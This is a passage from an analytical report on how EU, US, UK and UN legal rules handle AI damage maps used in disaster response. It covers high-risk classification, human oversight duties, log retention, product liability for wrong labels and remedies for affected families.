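Legislators have given providers of high-risk AI systems longer to prepare because they wanted technical standards and other support to be ready first. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the amendments reported in InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products as a safety component will apply from 2 August 2028. The Society for Computers & Law says the amendments were adopted on 29 June 2026. Damage-mapping software would normally count as stand-alone,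 so an agency that uses it during floods in autumn 2027 won't yet have these duties.

### Whether a damage map is high-risk

Annex III includes systems intended to dispatch emergency first response services, such as police, firefighters and medical aid, or to set priorities for dispatching them. It also includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. Whether a damage map falls under either heading depends on its intended use.

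| Intended use of the map | On the high-risk list? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Send rescue crews to the worst streets first | Very likely | It sets priorities for emergency first response |
| Decide which households get a public grant | Likely, if the grant is essential assistance | It helps to determine eligibility |
| Choose areas where a charity offers its own money | Probably not | The charity isn't acting for a public authority |
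| Estimate debris in each district | Probably not | Clearing debris later isn't first response |

A provider might argue that its model only labels and that people set the priorities. This argument is stronger if dispatchers combine the map with emergency calls and reports from crews. It is weak on the first day after a disaster if the map is all they have, because a street without flags then gets the lowest priority. The model then materially influences the outcome, even if it never produces a ranked list.

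The law defines a system's intended use by what the provider says about it, including in instructions and advertising. Robinson and colleagues call HASTE's maps "prioritization aids". A provider that used that phrase to market software to European fire services would struggle to claim that the software wasn't meant for setting priorities. A provider could instead describe its system as a general tool for studying images. If an agency then changed the system's purpose to dispatching crews, the Act would treat the agency as the provider, with all the provider's duties. An emergency manager without access to the training data would struggle to meet them.

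It is less clear whether an agency that only receives a finished map is a deployer. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, and a manager reading a PDF may not be doing that. The contractor who ran the model would then be the deployer, even though the manager decides where the crews go. The judges in SCHUFA were worried about the same gap between the organisation that understood the output and the one that acted on it.

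### Assigning oversight and keeping records

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and ignore or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

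These duties fit the evidence better than a rule that a person must approve every case. They require the reviewer to have authority, so an agency can't comply by appointing someone who isn't allowed to stop a map. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires the reviewer to have evidence besides the image. An agency could train its analyst well, give her the power to change any label, and still ask her to check 10,000 buildings in a day. A regulator could object that such oversight isn't effective, though the agency might not learn this until after the disaster.

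The rule for facial recognition is stricter. At least two people must separately verify a match from a high-risk remote identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. This rule has a similar weakness, because the same lookalike can fool both people, as in Detroit.

Deployers must also monitor the system, stop using it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, and check that any input data they control are suitable. That last duty would cover a reduced-resolution image like the one from Dekle Beach if the agency using the model controlled the images.

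The Act's record-keeping requirements are too weak for disaster work. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. But an insurance claim or repair permit may reveal a missed building a year later. By then, an agency that kept the logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the record of which image and model version produced the label. The logs may also omit the reviewer's reasons for changing or keeping a label, so an agency has to decide to record them.

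People affected by a high-risk system have some rights that don't depend on the decision being fully automated. A deployer must tell them when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 also gives a person the right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right could help the family whose grant an official refused after a brief look at the label, because Article 22 of the GDPR might not cover a decision in which the official took a real part. It is less useful to a family that never appeared on a list and received no decision.

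### Who pays for the harm

The AI Act provides for fines but doesn't give injured people a claim for compensation. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people prove that a developer or user of AI was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The main new way to seek compensation at EU level is the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under this directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

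The directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on a company's servers. It excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a damage model is not liable under it, but a company that builds the volunteer's model into a paid product can be liable for its defects.

The directive's introductory text also excludes information, such as the content of a digital file. This may be the hardest point for damage maps. The model that produced a wrong label is software, but the agency may have received only a file of labels. A company that sold the map and kept the model to itself could argue that it had supplied information. A court might answer that the company used a defective product to provide its service. The claimant would then have to show that the product had been placed on the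 market or put into service.

The law covers only some kinds of loss.

- If a rescue crew comes late because of a wrong label and a trapped resident's injuries get worse, her injury is covered.
- If an agency demolishes a repairable house because of the label, the owner has lost property, which is also covered.
- If a family doesn't get a grant because of the label, it has suffered a purely financial loss, which isn't.

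Even the injured resident might have trouble proving a defect, because every damage model misses some buildings. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court takes its instructions and labelling into account. A model advertised as finding 95% of collapsed houses looks defective if it finds 43% in ordinary use, but a model that missed her house may not be defective if it finds 80% and its maker told agencies that it would miss one in five.

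To make that comparison, she needs the maker's test results. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence while protecting its trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or plainly malfunctioned in ordinary use. In very complex cases, a claimant who still finds it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage after disclosure may only need to show that it is likely. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

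Under the directive, a manufacturer also can't pay the injured person less because a third party, such as the agency analyst who reviews the system's output, made a mistake too. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the agency under national law. A disclaimer in its contract with the agency can't reduce the injured person's claim either. Some developers accept more responsibility than the law requires, as the maker of the autonomous eye-screening system has done.

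EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A claimant can't normally rely on a directive directly against a private company, so if her country is late, its courts may have to apply the old law as best they can. Either way, the old law will still cover products placed on the market before that date, and it doesn't clearly treat software as a product. A model sold in 2025 and used after a storm in 2027 could therefore fall under the old law, unless a later update changed it substantially enough to count as a new product.

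### American and British tests

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets AI policy for US federal agencies. The memorandum treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's safety or their access to important government services. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train the people who run them, and give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. They are supposed to stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements unless a senior official grants a waiver.

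Whether the output of FEMA's damage model counts as a "principal basis" for a decision may depend on how FEMA used it. If the OECD catalogue's figures are right, the output was the main reason nobody reviewed most of the structures after Hurricane Ian. If that affected when survivors got help, the output was arguably a principal basis for the delay. But if FEMA used the output only to estimate the scale of the disaster, and survivors could apply regardless, it wasn't a principal basis for anyone's award.

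The memorandum binds federal agencies, so it doesn't cover a county emergency manager or the American Red Cross. It is also an internal government instruction, which a survivor can't sue to enforce. She can appeal FEMA's decision on her own application, normally within 60 days, and include an inspector's or contractor's report. Federal disaster law protects the government from claims over how its agencies use their discretion, which makes it hard for her to get compensation for a badly chosen order of inspections.

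Britain has kept a version of Article 22 but reversed its default. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations fully automate most significant decisions, provided they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as fully automated if it is taken without "meaningful human involvement". In judging this, the organisation must consider how far profiling determined the result.

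The Home Office's asylum summaries are a difficult case under this test. An official decides each claim and can read the whole interview. But if she reads only the passages that the summary mentions, the model has determined what she knows about the interview. Her involvement could still count as meaningful under the Act, because she makes the final decision and has authority to reject the summary. A lawyer for the applicant would want to know how much of the transcript she read.

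| Rule | What decides whether it applies | What a routine signature changes |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether others draw strongly on an automated output | Little, if the outcome almost always follows the output |
| EU AI Act | Whether the use is listed and the system materially influences decisions | Nothing by itself |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Whether the output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Nothing by itself |
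| UK Act of 2025 | Whether a person is meaningfully involved | Nothing, if a court sees that it is only routine |

An agency therefore gains little under any of these rules by adding someone who approves whatever the model produces. Adding a reviewer who does real work helps the agency most under the UK test, because her involvement can mean the decision no longer counts as automated. Under the AI Act and the US memorandum, the system can remain high-risk or high-impact even with an excellent reviewer, because those rules require human review as one of their safeguards.

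### Maps from aid organisations

Many of the disasters described earlier happened outside the EU, the United States and Britain, and UN bodies made or used some of the maps. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from legal process in its member states unless it waives that immunity. Without a waiver, a Jamaican family couldn't sue the UN Satellite Centre or UNDP in a local court over a wrong label. The EU's AI Act wouldn't help them either, because it generally applies to systems that are sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there.

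The same convention requires the UN to provide a suitable way to settle private disputes, such as claims for injury. This obligation proved weak in Haiti, where UN peacekeepers were the likely source of a cholera outbreak that began in 2010 and killed nearly 10,000 people. In 2013, the UN declared the victims' claims "not receivable" because they would involve a review of political and policy matters. Victims then sued in New York, arguing that the UN had lost its immunity by offering them no other remedy. A US appeals court rejected the argument in 2016. The UN later apologised and promised help to affected communities, but did not accept legal liability.

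A claim against the UN over a damage map would probably be harder, because more steps separate a label from a loss and the UN often only advises the government. When Venezuelan officials used UNDP's analysis to decide where to send engineers, the decision was theirs, and UN immunity doesn't protect a government in its own courts. Whether a resident could challenge such a decision depends on national law, the independence of the judges, and whether anyone told her that a map had played a part.

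Companies and charities that supply maps have no such general immunity. A resident might in principle sue Microsoft or Google for negligence, but she would have to show, possibly in a foreign court, that the company owed her a duty of care when it gave a map to an aid agency. The American Red Cross can also be sued in US courts, but a family it refuses may have no legal claim, because people don't usually have a right to a charity's money.

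Humanitarian maps often carry a warning that the analysis is preliminary and nobody has confirmed it on the ground. These warnings are useful when a manager reads them and sends someone to check. But they are addressed to the map's users, and the family in a wrongly labelled house never agreed to them. A warning can also be lost when the data is passed on, for example when an analyst copies the labels into a spreadsheet without the notes.

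Many aid organisations follow the Core Humanitarian Standard, a voluntary code that commits them to giving people a safe way to complain and to acting on the complaints. UNDP has a compliance unit that investigates complaints from people who believe its projects have harmed them. These procedures can get a house reassessed or a programme changed much sooner than a lawsuit could, but they can't make an organisation with immunity pay damages.

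They also depend on the person knowing they have something to complain about, and a family outside GiveDirectly's chosen areas might not know. An organisation could partly address this by publishing which areas its map covered and how it chose among them, and by letting anyone request a visit without first showing that the map was wrong.
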